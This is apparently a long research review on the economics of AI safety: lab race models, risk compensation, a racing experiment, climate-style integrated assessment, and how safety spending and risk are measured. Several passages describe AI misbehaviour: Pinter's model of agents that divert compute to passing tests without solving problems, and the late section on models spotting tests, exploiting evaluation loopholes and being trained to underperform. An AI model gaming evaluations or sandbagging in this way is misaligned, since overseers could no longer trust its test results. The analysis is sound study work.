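In one case of the race model, labs cannot offset a safety requirement by developing faster. Four racing labs already put 95 percent of their compute into capability research. If they had to spend 25 percent on safety, capability research would fall to 75 percent because they have no other compute to draw on. The risk would drop from 81 to about 54 percent, a larger reduction than three labs get from the same requirement.

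Competition between states could also offset safety gains. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* models two states racing to deploy a risky technology. It finds that if the states are not yet using the riskiest versions, they may respond to safety improvements by taking more risks, which can weaken or reverse the gains. States already using the riskiest versions have less room to take more risks.

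Safety measures might also do harm even if no lab develops faster. *AI Safety* (2024) describes a rock climber who is certain to fall, so using chalk only lets her climb higher before she does. If AI systems keep growing more powerful and a serious failure is certain, a measure that postpones the failure could make it worse. The argument depends on the failure being certain, since a measure that prevents it altogether is worth having. The race model can't test this argument because all catastrophes in the model are equally bad, regardless of when they happen.

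### One lab's restraint, open publication and the accord

A lab that worries about the race could slow down alone. The table shows what happens when one of the three labs does this and the others respond.

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk | Risk if all three adopted the restrained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

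One lab acting alone achieves 27 to 30 percent of the risk reduction that a common rule at the same research share would bring, slightly less than its share of the industry. Its rivals do not cancel its efforts here; they slow down because each now has only one serious competitor. If they had stayed at 50 percent research, the most restrained lab would have lowered the total risk only to about 61 percent.

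This response depends on the size of the prize. If one lab shows slight restraint, its rivals slow down when the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times the value of one lab's business, where N is the number of labs, and speed up when it is worth less. For three labs the threshold is 3, exactly the ratio that Gan assumes, so any lower ratio would make the rivals speed up.

At 0.06 percent research, the restrained lab would finish about four years after its rivals and have roughly a 1 percent chance of winning the prize. A voluntary promise by all three labs to keep to that pace would fail because each could gain by breaking it.

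Open publication also removes the incentive to race. If every lab published its capability findings immediately and all of them worked from the same frontier, no lab could get ahead, and research by any of them would raise the danger for all in the same proportion as it brought forward the gains. Gan finds that, in the model, the labs would slow down to the same pace as under the common rule without anyone enforcing it.

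Real publication falls well short of this. A lab gets a head start by delaying release or keeping research private. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who can read published findings. Publishing safety findings, as joint research programmes propose, would not have the same effect, because the labs could still compete on capability.

The White House accord sets no speed limit, so it does not change the racing threshold of 8.3 percent. Its safety audits could still lower risk by leading labs to do more safety work. But even if every lab raised its safety share to 25 percent as a result, the risk would be 54 percent. Gan does not model how well audits work, so this argument about the labs' incentives is not evidence that audits are ineffective.

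### How people behave in a small race

The race model assumes that labs precisely weigh danger against the prize. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) observed people making a simpler version of this choice. They recruited 471 participants online, and their main analysis covers 338 people from 172 pairs.

Each participant played a company racing against one other company. In every round, both chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half. Unsafe development also paid more in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2.

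The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. In the 90 percent group, two players who always chose safe development could each expect 59 points, while two who always chose unsafe development could expect about 7.

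| Maximum risk of a setback | Participants | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% |

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted before the experiment that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. Neither prediction came true. The researchers later added the 10 percent group, which made unsafe choices more often, but the difference was only just statistically significant. It was no longer significant after adjusting for nationality and other characteristics. Nationality matters here because 69 percent of people in that group were South African, compared with 23 percent of those in the 60 percent group.

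The evidence that falling behind leads to recklessness is weaker than the title suggests. That finding came from a search through the data after the predictions had failed. If both players had made safe choices in the previous round, falling one step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, which would turn a 50 percent chance into 57 percent. This result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just made an unsafe choice, those further ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to make another.

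A rival's behaviour was more clearly associated with unsafe choices. For a player who had just been safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were more than 80 percent higher if the opponent had made an unsafe move. But some pairs may contain two bolder people, and when the researchers accounted for each pair's general level of risk-taking, the increase shrank to about a third and narrowly missed statistical significance. They caution that none of these associations isolates cause and effect, since each choice depends on everything that happened earlier in the race.

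The experiment also allows a rough estimate of the offset. Someone who chose unsafe development in 56 percent of rounds and won would face a setback risk of about 33 percent in the 60 percent group. The same behaviour would carry a risk of 5.6 percent in the 10 percent group, but people there chose unsafe development in 64 percent of rounds, which raised the risk to 6.4 percent. On these averages, people lost only about 3 percent of the safety gain by choosing unsafe development more often. Between the 90 and 60 percent groups, they lost none of it.

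That is much less than the 26 to 34 percent in the race model. The comparison is loose, because the setback hurt only the winner while an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone, and because participants were playing for a few pounds. Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much of the unsafe play was due to competition. But the results give reason to doubt that labs would respond to a change in danger as exactly as the model assumes. If they hardly respond to danger, faster development would cancel out little of the safety gain, and making labs liable for more of the harm would also slow them down less.

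### Assumptions that could reverse the result

Labs in the race model earn nothing from customers during the takeoff, so they lose no revenue by moving all of their customers' compute into capability research, as they do when the safety share is 25 percent. A real lab needs revenue to pay for its chips and would probably move much less. If it didn't reduce its customers' share of compute at all, the safety requirement would slow the race instead of speeding it up, as in the case where the risk falls to 36 percent.

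Safety work can also reduce a developer's revenue. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that a developer who delays a release for more testing may lose market share to a less cautious one. But work on everyday errors can bring in money, as in Tsoy's model. It is unknown which of these effects is strongest, so the offset in the model is better read as one possible value than as a forecast.

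Gan also fixes the labs' safety share, because labs that gain nothing from customers would otherwise move the customers' compute into safety. In reality, a lab might cut its own safety budget when outside research improves. Trammell calls this response crowding out and treats it separately from risk compensation. It would make the total loss larger than the offset alone. Labs might also behave differently if they could adjust their pace after watching one another, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, instead of choosing one research share for the whole period.

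The case for a common speed rule depends on what labs learn in the extra time. If they learned nothing, each month of delay would only add exposure, V would be negative, and labs would have no reason to slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule. If safety research were 10 percent more productive than assumed, the value of another month at the common rule's very slow pace would fall by a third, so the labs could agree on a somewhat faster pace.

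If the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ makes 50 percent research a stable choice. If κ stays at 0.075 and the takeoff would last 12 months at that share, labs go straight to the limit of 95 percent, which would leave them no room to offset a safety requirement by racing harder. The AI Futures Project's published median forecasts for the length of this period range from 9 to 18 months, so the offset that Gan calculates applies to the slower forecasts.

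## What integrated assessment finds about partial commitments

Most agreements leave somebody out. A safety commitment might bind three leading labs but not a fourth, and the three would then have to do more to achieve the same total reduction in risk. Climate economists have estimated the cost of such gaps with integrated assessment models, which link a model of the economy to a model of a physical or technical risk and compare policies by cost and result. No published integrated assessment of AI appears to compare fragmented with coordinated safety commitments among several developers and report a cost ratio. The reasoning behind the climate results can help with AI, but the cost ratios were estimated for emissions.

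### Joining an economy to a physical risk

Energy economists and climate scientists long used separate models. Nordhaus (2011), in *Integrated Economic and Climate Modeling*, recalls that a US National Academy of Sciences study in the late 1970s identified climate change as a key long-term issue, although none of its energy models included carbon dioxide emissions. Climate scientists' models started from fixed emissions scenarios, so they could not represent how warming might slow the economy and thereby change emissions.

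Nordhaus's DICE model links the economy and the climate in 18 equations. The world economy produces goods and emissions. The emissions build up and raise the temperature, and the warming destroys part of what the economy produces. Governments can avoid some emissions by giving up output today. An algorithm searches for the path of reductions that makes people best off over time, with less weight on later generations. To compare everything people value in one unit, the model puts a money value on health and the environment as well as on market goods. A companion model, RICE, does the same for 12 regions.

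Integrated assessment is least reliable for catastrophes. Nordhaus calibrated the damage formula for warming of 1 to 4 degrees Celsius and warns that it is of limited use for catastrophic climate change, because its form keeps losses below 100 percent of output. This limitation would matter more in a model of AI safety, where catastrophe would be the main case.

### What it costs when some countries stay out

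In DICE, the cost of cutting emissions rises steeply with the size of the cut. If every country takes part, avoiding a share μ of world emissions costs

k · μ^θ

where k sets the scale and θ sets how steeply the cost rises. Now suppose that only countries with a share φ of the world's emissions take part. To reach the same world total, they must avoid μ/φ of their own emissions. They also make up only φ of the world economy, so their total bill is

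φ · k · (μ/φ)^θ = φ^(1−θ) · k · μ^θ

Incomplete participation therefore multiplies the total cost by φ^(1−θ). *The Impact of Treaty Nonparticipation on the Costs of Slowing Global Warming* (Nordhaus, 2009) examines this problem. The 2007 version of DICE sets θ at 2.8, which gives the third column of the table.

| Share of emissions taking part | Cut each participant must make | Total cost of the same world reduction | World reduction for the same money |
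|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1× | 1× | 100% |
| 75% | 1.3× | 1.7× | 83% |
| 66% | 1.5× | 2.1× | 77% |
| 50% | 2× | 3.5× | 64% |
| One third | 3× | 7.2× | 49% |

The last column, which follows from the same equation, gives a less alarming result because it holds spending fixed. If half the world stays out and the rest spend what everyone would have spent together, they still achieve 64 percent of the reduction, at about 1.6 times the cost per tonne. The multiplier of 3.5 applies only if they keep the original target, because the extra tonnes are the most expensive. A government with a fixed target would therefore judge the same gap in participation very differently from one with a fixed budget.

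The 66 percent and one-third rows correspond to the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set binding emissions limits for richer countries. Nordhaus reports that the treaty originally covered 66 percent of 1990 world emissions. The United States withdrew in 2001 and developing countries grew quickly, so by 2010 the share was about a third. The treaty achieved less as a result, since nobody paid seven times as much to compensate. In models, extending it would do little for the climate.

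Partial participation also limits how far world emissions can fall, whatever the participants spend. The European Union's emissions trading scheme, where strict enforcement was most likely, covered about 8 percent of world emissions, so eliminating all of them would have cut the world total by only that much.

Several simplifications make the formula's estimate too low. It assumes outsiders have the same costs as participants, so it misses the extra loss when the cheapest reductions are outside the agreement. It assumes outsiders' emissions stay the same, though factories may move to countries without limits (leakage). It also assumes participants divide the work among themselves as cheaply as possible. A common carbon tax would encourage this, since each country would cut emissions until the next tonne cost as much to cut as the tax. In *To Tax or Not to Tax*, Nordhaus compares such taxes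 with the Kyoto Protocol's fixed emissions limits and prefers the taxes, but nobody knows how to tax AI hazard by the unit.

Participation also affects the best warming target. Rose, in the online magazine Weekly Hubris, summarises a case from a book by Nordhaus. If the whole world takes part, the combined cost of climate damage and emissions cuts is lowest at 2.3 degrees of warming, where it is nearly 3 percent of world income. If half the world stays out, the cost is lowest at 3.8 degrees, where it is just under 4 percent. Much of the harm from partial participation thus comes from emissions cuts that are no longer worth making.

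These calculations take the number of participants as given. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, asks which agreements countries would stay in. Without penalties for outsiders, the only stable groups hardly cut emissions, because each country does better by leaving the cuts to others. Small trade penalties on outsiders are enough to hold a large group together.

### How far the climate reasoning applies to AI

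Some of this logic also applies to AI safety. Safety work probably has rising marginal costs, as in Gan's model of compute allocation, and a catastrophe at a lab outside the agreement would harm the participants. Leakage is also plausible, since customers of a lab that slows down may move to a competitor that has made no commitment.

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, but safety efforts have no such common unit. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) points out that evaluators can reach different verdicts on the same model depending on how they classify risks and which tests they run. Two safeguards may also overlap, so that the second adds little. So although we can add up the tonnes that several countries avoid emitting, the sum of several labs' safety budgets may be a poor measure of how much they reduce risk.

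Counting participants can be just as misleading. In the earlier example of two careful labs and a careless one, an agreement between the careful labs would include two thirds of the labs but cover only 9 percent of the hazard. A commitment by the careless lab alone would cover the other 91 percent.

Safety findings also differ from emissions cuts in that outsiders can copy them. An extension of the participation formula gives an idea of how much this matters. Suppose that the participating labs account for half of the industry's hazard and that the cost of removing hazard rises with the square of the amount. For every unit the participants remove at their own labs, let the outsiders' hazard fall by c units because they copy the methods. The participants then need to remove only 1/(1 + c) as much as they would without copying, and the cost of a given total reduction, compared with an industry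 in which every lab takes part and does its own work, is

2 / (1 + c)²

If development moves to outside labs and raises their hazard, c is negative. The numbers below are invented, including the square.

| Outsiders' hazard for each unit the participants remove | Cost of the same total reduction |
|---|---|
| Rises by 0.2 | 3.1× |
| Stays the same | 2.0× |
| Falls by 0.25 | 1.3× |
| Falls by 0.5 | 0.9× |
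| Falls by 1 | 0.5× |

With enough copying, the partial agreement costs less than having every lab do its own work, because half the labs pay and the rest get the findings free. If participants also copied from one another, it would cost even less. So partial participation could be a serious problem for safeguards that each lab has to run on its own models, but a much smaller one for published research. The burden on the labs that pay may still be the reason they refuse to take part.

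How much outsiders can copy depends on the kind of work. Labs may hold back methods that also make models more capable. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) points out that tests of whether a model could help build biological or nuclear weapons involve information that governments want to keep secret, which makes sharing harder between countries such as the United States and China. If outsiders used a shared method mainly to build stronger models, c could be negative.

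### Models of AI that come close

Several recent models have some of the parts that an integrated assessment of safety commitments would need. *GATE* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, combines a compute-based model of AI development with a model of automation and economic growth. Users can compare policies and investment paths, but GATE is designed to simulate the economic effects of automation, not to compare safety commitments.

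Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, add AI to DICE but measure only climate damage. Under weak climate policy, AI adds 0.1 degrees to warming by 2100 if its economic effect resembles that of earlier information technology, and 0.8 degrees if it resembles an industrial revolution. The climate costs cancel about a fifth of AI's economic gains in the first case and a quarter in the second.

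*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) focuses on the risk of losing control of AI. It finds that a benevolent planner would pay a large amount on humanity's behalf to avoid extinction, even when extinction is unlikely. If no spending could remove the risk entirely, the planner might prefer not to develop the most advanced AI. Like Jones's model, this one has a single decision-maker, so it has no separate budgets to compare with a joint one.

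*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) models several decision-makers but no wider economy. It extends Tan's race to any number of players, each of whom has a project with a fluctuating value and deploys it when that value crosses a threshold. Two players can make a deal that raises the value of both projects, for example from 10 to 12 each if cooperation adds 20 percent. This brings both players closer to deploying, so the deal does not make the race safer unless it also leads them to adopt a safer threshold.

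### An economy of firms with unreliable AI agents

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements paper, comes nearest to the question. It models an economy in which firms hand computing capacity to AI agents. Each agent uses some of it for productive work and diverts the rest to a task its owner did not authorise, such as passing software tests without solving the problem. The firms use AI but do not develop it. The model measures human welfare, based on what people can consume now and later, so it does not put a price on a unit of risk reduction.

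Diversion at one firm endangers the others. If X is the total capacity that agents divert, the probability of a loss that hits the whole economy is

1 − e^(−ξX)

which is the familiar formula for the probability of a catastrophe, with ξX as the cumulative hazard. An agent that diverts b units maximises

expected share of income kept after any loss × profit + ψ · log(1 + b/b₀)

The second term is the agent's reward from the unauthorised task. The weight ψ sets how much that reward counts, and b₀ sets how quickly it levels off.

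Falling wages limit diversion. When agents divert more capacity, firms need fewer workers alongside the capacity that remains useful, so wages fall. Cheaper labour makes the remaining useful AI work more profitable, so the agents, which also value profit, have less reason to divert more. A greater danger of a common loss makes useful work less attractive and so encourages diversion, because a loss would destroy part of the firms' income but none of the agents' reward for passing tests.

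With some inputs, the same economy can settle at very different levels of risk. In one of Pinter's illustrations, agents may divert about 3, 35 or 87 percent of capacity, depending on how much they expect one another to divert. Under his formula, the corresponding probabilities of a common loss are roughly 14, 83 and 99 percent. The middle outcome is unstable because a small change in expectations would push the economy away from it.

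To estimate realistic values, Pinter asked four language models three times each. Their central answers imply a single outcome with fairly little diversion, and the danger of a common loss adds little to it. These answers are guesses from the kind of system whose reliability is in question, and they can't replace data on how often agents misuse the capacity they have.

### A joint cut in capacity, and a charge on half the economy

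Firms in the model tend to install too much AI capacity when the economy has one sector. In a numerical example, they stop at a capacity of 1, where another unit costs 0.200 and is worth the same to its owner. That unit is worth only 0.141 to society, because it raises wages, which leads agents to divert more, and the added diversion makes a common loss more likely. Welfare is highest at a capacity of 0.86. A single firm that cut back would lose profit without noticeably changing wages or risk, so the firms would have to cut back together.

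Pinter then divides the economy into two sectors and puts a charge on AI capacity in one or both. This is the model's closest equivalent to a partial commitment. In his example, agents in sector 1 divert about 61 percent of their capacity, while agents in sector 2 divert 0.25 percent. The table shows the effect per unit of charge, starting from no charge.

| | Sector 1 only | Sector 2 only | Both sectors |
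|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity in sector 1 | −0.440 | +0.021 | −0.419 |
| Capacity in sector 2 | +0.019 | −0.484 | −0.465 |
| Total diversion | −0.279 | +0.024 | −0.256 |
| Welfare | +0.029 | −0.007 | +0.022 |

When only one sector is charged, some capacity moves to the other, as expected from leakage, but only about 4 percent of what the charged sector loses. The choice of which sector to charge matters far more. A charge on sector 1 alone raises welfare more than a charge on both, while a charge on sector 2 alone does harm. Sector 2 uses nearly all its capacity productively, and its output makes sector 1's product scarcer and more valuable. This gives agents in sector 1, the dangerous sector, a reason to return to useful work, and shrinking sector 2 weakens that incentive.

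This exception depends on people using the two sectors' products together, as they do with devices and software. If buyers can easily replace one product with the other, a larger sector 2 no longer reduces total diversion. With the labour share in this example, that happens when a 1 percent rise in one product's relative price reduces its relative sales by at least 3.5 percent. Chatbots from competing labs are probably close substitutes, so a frontier lab's expansion is unlikely to make a rival's systems safer in this way.

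### More checking by every firm

In an extension of the model, firms can pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder for an agent to get credit for code that doesn't work. Verification lowers ψ, the weight on the unauthorised task, and costs more per unit as firms do more of it. It reduces diversion, but people are not necessarily better off when every firm does more of it.

A firm deciding alone assumes that wages will stay the same, so it expects better checks to produce more useful AI work and more profit from that work. But when every firm improves its checks, they all want more workers to go with the extra AI output. The number of workers is fixed, so wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which gives the agents some reason to divert capacity again. Each firm's verification therefore achieves less than the firm expected when it paid for it. Pinter finds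 that without the danger of a common loss, firms would buy slightly too much verification, and a small joint reduction would raise welfare.

The danger of a common loss is a reason to buy more checks, since each firm's checks also protect the others. This benefit may or may not outweigh the effect of higher wages. As with the offset in Gan's race model, the response to a safety measure undoes part of its benefit. But the wage effect does not require a race, and the response comes from the AI agents, not from labs that feel safer.

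A joint shift of spending from AI capacity to verification works more reliably. Suppose each firm has 100 units of capacity, of which its agent diverts 10. The firms agree to install only 99 and spend the savings on checks, and diversion falls to 9. They still have 90 useful units, so production and wages stay the same. Less diversion also lowers the danger of a common loss, which leads the agents to do a little more useful work. These numbers are invented, but Pinter shows that a small shift of this kind raises welfare even in cases where adding verification without cutting capacity would not.

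The shift has to be joint because each firm has already chosen the mix of capacity and checks that suits it best, and most of the gain from lower risk goes to others. The result holds only for small changes from that starting point, and only if the danger does not reinforce itself so strongly that the economy is near a tipping point. It also assumes that owners know how well their checks work. Still, it supports the idea that what a common rule covers can matter as much as how much it makes firms spend. In Gan's model, too, a minimum for safety works better when combined with a limit on capability research.

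### One controller for several firms

Pinter first assumes that each agent is too small to affect wages or economy-wide risk, then considers a single controller that directs the agents of many firms, as an outside AI provider might. The controller takes into account the profits of all its client firms, but also their agents' rewards for the unauthorised task. This case models concentrated control over AI, and a joint safety programme would have different aims.

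Concentration has two opposing effects. A large controller recognises that diversion lowers wages for all its clients, which makes diversion less costly. But it also takes account of the danger that diversion creates for all of them, which a small agent ignores. With a share α of all firms, it values useful work as a small agent would, multiplied by

1 − ℓα + α(1 − ℓ)ea/γ

Here ℓ is labour's share of revenue, a is the capacity in useful use, and γ is the percentage by which output rises when useful capacity grows by 1 percent. e measures how quickly people's expected retained income falls as diversion rises. If the whole expression is greater than 1, the controller diverts less than independent agents would.

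With three equal controllers and a labour share of 40 percent, the wage effect alone makes useful work look 13 percent less rewarding. If γ = 0.2 and 90 percent of capacity is put to useful work, the other effect is larger, and concentrated control reduces diversion, only if diverting another 1 percent of capacity would lower expected income by more than about 0.15 percent. In the illustration with three possible outcomes, where a common loss destroys 99 percent of income, the fall at the safest outcome is nearly 5 percent, so concentration would help. If losses are mild or depend little on diversion, putting more firms under one controller increases diversion.

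## How well spending and risk reduction can be measured

Researchers would need to know what developers spend on safety and how much that spending lowers risk to replace the economic models' assumptions with data. Spending is easier to measure than risk reduction, but labs disclose little about it and have no common definition of safety spending.

### What counts as safety spending

Much research makes a model both safer and more useful. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that a regulator would struggle to separate safety research from capability research, because companies know more about the work and most projects are a mixture. It proposes requiring labs to publish the code and results of whatever they count as safety research. A lab that used its safety compute to strengthen its models would then supply all the compute but share the benefit with its rivals.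 But labs might keep their newest code out of such experiments, which could make the findings less useful. The paper's projections assume that, even with publication, setting aside 25 percent of compute for safety research would advance capabilities as much as an extra 5 percent of compute for capability research.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, classify compute more strictly, counting any that improves capabilities as capability compute even if it also improves safety. Their example company devotes 64 percent of its compute to capability research, 4 percent to other research and 4 percent to classifiers that watch for misuse. Most of the rest serves customers or is idle. The table shows how much this company could claim to spend on safety if all of that other research were safety work. The last row adds the assumption that a tenth of the capability research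 makes models safer.

| What the company counts as safety | Share of all compute |
|---|---|
| Research that does little for capabilities | 4% |
| The same, plus misuse classifiers | 8% |
| The same, plus capability research that also improves safety | 14% |

A strict definition of safety spending can understate the cost of risk reduction because it leaves out research with both safety and commercial uses, which may also lower risk. A broad definition counts work the lab would have done anyway. Ideally, the cost would include only what a lab would not have spent for commercial reasons. If a $100 million project brings in $70 million of extra profit before its own cost is subtracted, its safety benefits cost $30 million. Outsiders can rarely make that calculation because they don't know what the lab would have done otherwise.

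Dean and Larsen think auditors could keep the error in a company's compute figures to about 6 percent, even if the company tried to mislead them. That is accurate enough to police a limit on capability research. But if the error is a share of all compute, it exceeds the 4 percent in the first row.

### What labs and funders disclose

Anthropic's estimate that safety took about 6 percent of its research compute is one of the few figures from inside a lab. It covers only July 13 to 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Safety's share of the company's total compute must be smaller. If research and development took 73 percent of the total, safety's share would be 4.4 percent, and if they took half, it would be 3 percent. Gan's models assume 5 percent of all compute, which is the right order of magnitude for this company in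 that week. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic adds that it would expect its numbers to shift if labs coordinated on the pace of development.

Figures for safety spending are easy to misread. Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* reported that Anthropic devoted between 6 and 12 percent of its computing resources to safety monitoring. EconoTimes reported that the 12 percent was the share of research compute that went to AI-driven research, so Scripps News seems to have merged two estimates.

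OpenAI's figure, reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026), has yet another base. An overhead is normally a percentage of the work that needs monitoring. If OpenAI monitored half of its compute use, a 20 percent overhead would add 10 percent to the total. The figure therefore doesn't show that OpenAI spends three times as much on safety as Anthropic. Constantin also reported that OpenAI paused some frontier training.

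Staff numbers are a third rough indicator. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports an estimate by Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, based on LinkedIn profiles, company websites and other public sources. Glass.ai identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3 percent of their more than 11,000 employees. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic called the estimate too low but gave no figures of their own. Anthropic objected that safety work is part of all its key teams, so the problem of mixed research applies here too. A small team can also use a great deal of compute, so the share of staff working on safety is weak evidence of a lab's total safety budget.

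Governments and philanthropies announce individual grants and budgets, but nobody appears to publish a reliable total for their spending in 2025 or 2026. Some of the figures in circulation are only proposals. For example, IFP, a US think tank, recommends that Congress provide at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing centre. The £27 million from the UK's Alignment Project, by contrast, has been awarded to researchers.

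### Costs that budgets leave out

When Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, the main cost was probably lost business, which does not appear in any safety budget. If the new model would have earned an extra $500 million a month, a six-week delay would cost Anthropic nearly $700 million. The loss to society could be smaller, since some customers would buy a similar service from a rival, or larger, since many customers value a service at more than its price.

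The size of the loss also depends on the period over which it is counted. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan models a lab that first spends a year using all its compute for safety research. It then follows its usual development path a year late, using any spare compute for more safety research. Customers get nothing until month 30, so they lose all of the value of their services over two years, but only 13 percent over five years. If safety research is as productive as Gan's main scenario assumes, the policy of this type with the smallest loss needs only 7.5 months of learning, and customers lose 4.1 percent of the value over five years. Gan reports lost services and risk separately, so readers can apply their own values to each.

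### What experts expect from mitigation

There are no catastrophes to count, so one alternative is to ask people who study AI. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may revise their own. The survey had three rounds, and 214 people completed them all.

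The survey covered 24 risks, and each expert rated the severity of only the ones they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, a much lower bar than human extinction. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new AI safeguards. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

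Average severity was between 0.36 and 0.53 points lower with mitigations, depending on the risk. This average can fall without any change in the probability of catastrophe. For example, moving 40 percentage points of probability from level 3 to level 2 lowers it by 0.4, the same amount as moving 10 percentage points from catastrophic to negligible.

Saeri and colleagues also report the probabilities, which are more useful here. For dangerous AI capabilities, the chance of catastrophe fell by about 10 percentage points to 12 percent, and for misaligned AI it fell by about 8 points to 9 percent. The researchers deliberately didn't attach a budget to these reductions, such as a percentage of GDP, because they feared it would anchor the answers to a number whose practical meaning would be unclear even to experts. A 10-point fall is therefore equally consistent with a programme costing $1 billion,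 or $100 million a point, and one costing $100 billion, or $10 billion a point.

Experts may also have imagined different measures, and the scenario did not specify whether companies would act jointly or separately. Estimates fell most for risks that started high, but Saeri and colleagues could not tell whether experts considered those risks easier to reduce or whether the estimates had further to fall. Some panel members volunteered, so the panel may also have been more worried than other specialists. The survey is good evidence that many experts expect mitigation to help, but not that one way of funding it is better than the other.

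### Where 75 and 40 percent come from

Scenario models give exact probabilities, but these can be no better than the judgments behind them. *How to pace the US frontier*, which the AI Futures Project wrote in about a week, estimates a 75 percent chance that a full-speed takeoff ends in irreversible AI takeover. That would fall to around 40 percent if independent assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. The project gave these numbers "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment.

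Gan needed a value for σ, the amount of safety knowledge a lab gains in a month, and nobody has measured it. The AI Futures Project's two percentages supplied one. Gan represented the system of assessors and caps as a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff, during which safety research continues at its usual share of compute. A risk of 75 percent is a cumulative hazard of 1.386, and 40 percent is 0.511, so σ has to satisfy

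0.00235 · (1 − e^(−12σ)) / σ + 1.386 · e^(−12σ) = 0.511

The first term, 0.018, is the danger from existing systems during the pause. The second is the danger of the later takeoff, which the year of research cuts from 1.386 to 0.493. The solution is σ = 0.086, which means that each month of research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. The middle row of the table is Gan's, and the other rows give the values that the same equation would produce if the AI Futures Project had chosen a different number.

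| Assumed risk with assessors and caps | σ | Later hazard removed by a month of research |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.117 | 11.0% |
| 40% | 0.086 | 8.3% |
| 50% | 0.060 | 5.8% |

A change of ten points in one illustrative judgment therefore changes the estimated productivity of safety research by about a third. It can also make the race model fail, because Gan finds that if the assumed risk is above about 49 percent, no value of a head start makes three labs choose the 50 percent research share the model is meant to explain.

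Gan chose σ so that a year of safety research would greatly reduce risk, so citing these models as evidence of that effect would be circular. They are better suited to working out what follows if the effect is real, such as whether research is more useful early or late. Gan describes the numbers as a scenario, not estimates.

### Why tests of the same model disagree

Tests provide direct evidence about a particular model, such as how often it helps with a cyberattack. A model that completes a dangerous task in a test can do so under those conditions, but one that fails might have succeeded if the tester had used better tools, different instructions or more attempts. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Companies could also train a model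 to underperform if a high score would bring stricter limits. The AI Futures Project expects that auditors could usually expose this by training the model further on the tested tasks.

The number of attack attempts alone can change a safeguard's apparent value. Suppose an attack on a model works in 10 percent of attempts, a new safeguard lowers this to 5 percent, and attempts are independent.

| Attempts allowed | Attack succeeds without the safeguard | Attack succeeds with it | Reduction |
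|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| 10 | 65% | 40% | 38% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 92% | 7% |

One evaluator could report that a safeguard halves the danger while another reports that the same safeguard barely helps. The first result applies if the company closes an attacker's account after one attempt, and the second applies if the attacker can keep trying. Estimating the probability of catastrophe from either result would also require knowing how many people will try and how much damage a successful attack would do.

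The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) calls for countries to coordinate their evaluations so that the results are comparable and others can review them. Many results are not public. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies have released since 2021. Only 31 had a published safety result specific to that model, and only nine of those results were available by launch. The companies may have run other tests privately, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for US developers.

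### Scorecards of company practice

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, grades developers in its AI Safety Index. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reproduces some grades from the summer 2025 edition. None of the seven companies scored above D for existential safety, meaning readiness for systems that match or exceed human abilities. Anthropic scored 1.0, Google DeepMind 0.77 and Meta 0.33. The grade covers a company's strategy, internal monitoring and controls, technical safety research and support for outside researchers.

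Scorecards let outsiders compare what companies do, but the scores have no known relationship to risk. Google DeepMind's score is more than twice Meta's, which doesn't show that its systems are half as dangerous. A company could raise its score by publishing a strategy it already had. If companies joined a common research fund, each member's score for supporting outside research might rise before the fund produced any findings, so a scorecard could make coordinated spending look effective too early. Averaging the scores would also give every company equal weight, although one careless company may create most of the risk.

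### Who caused the improvement

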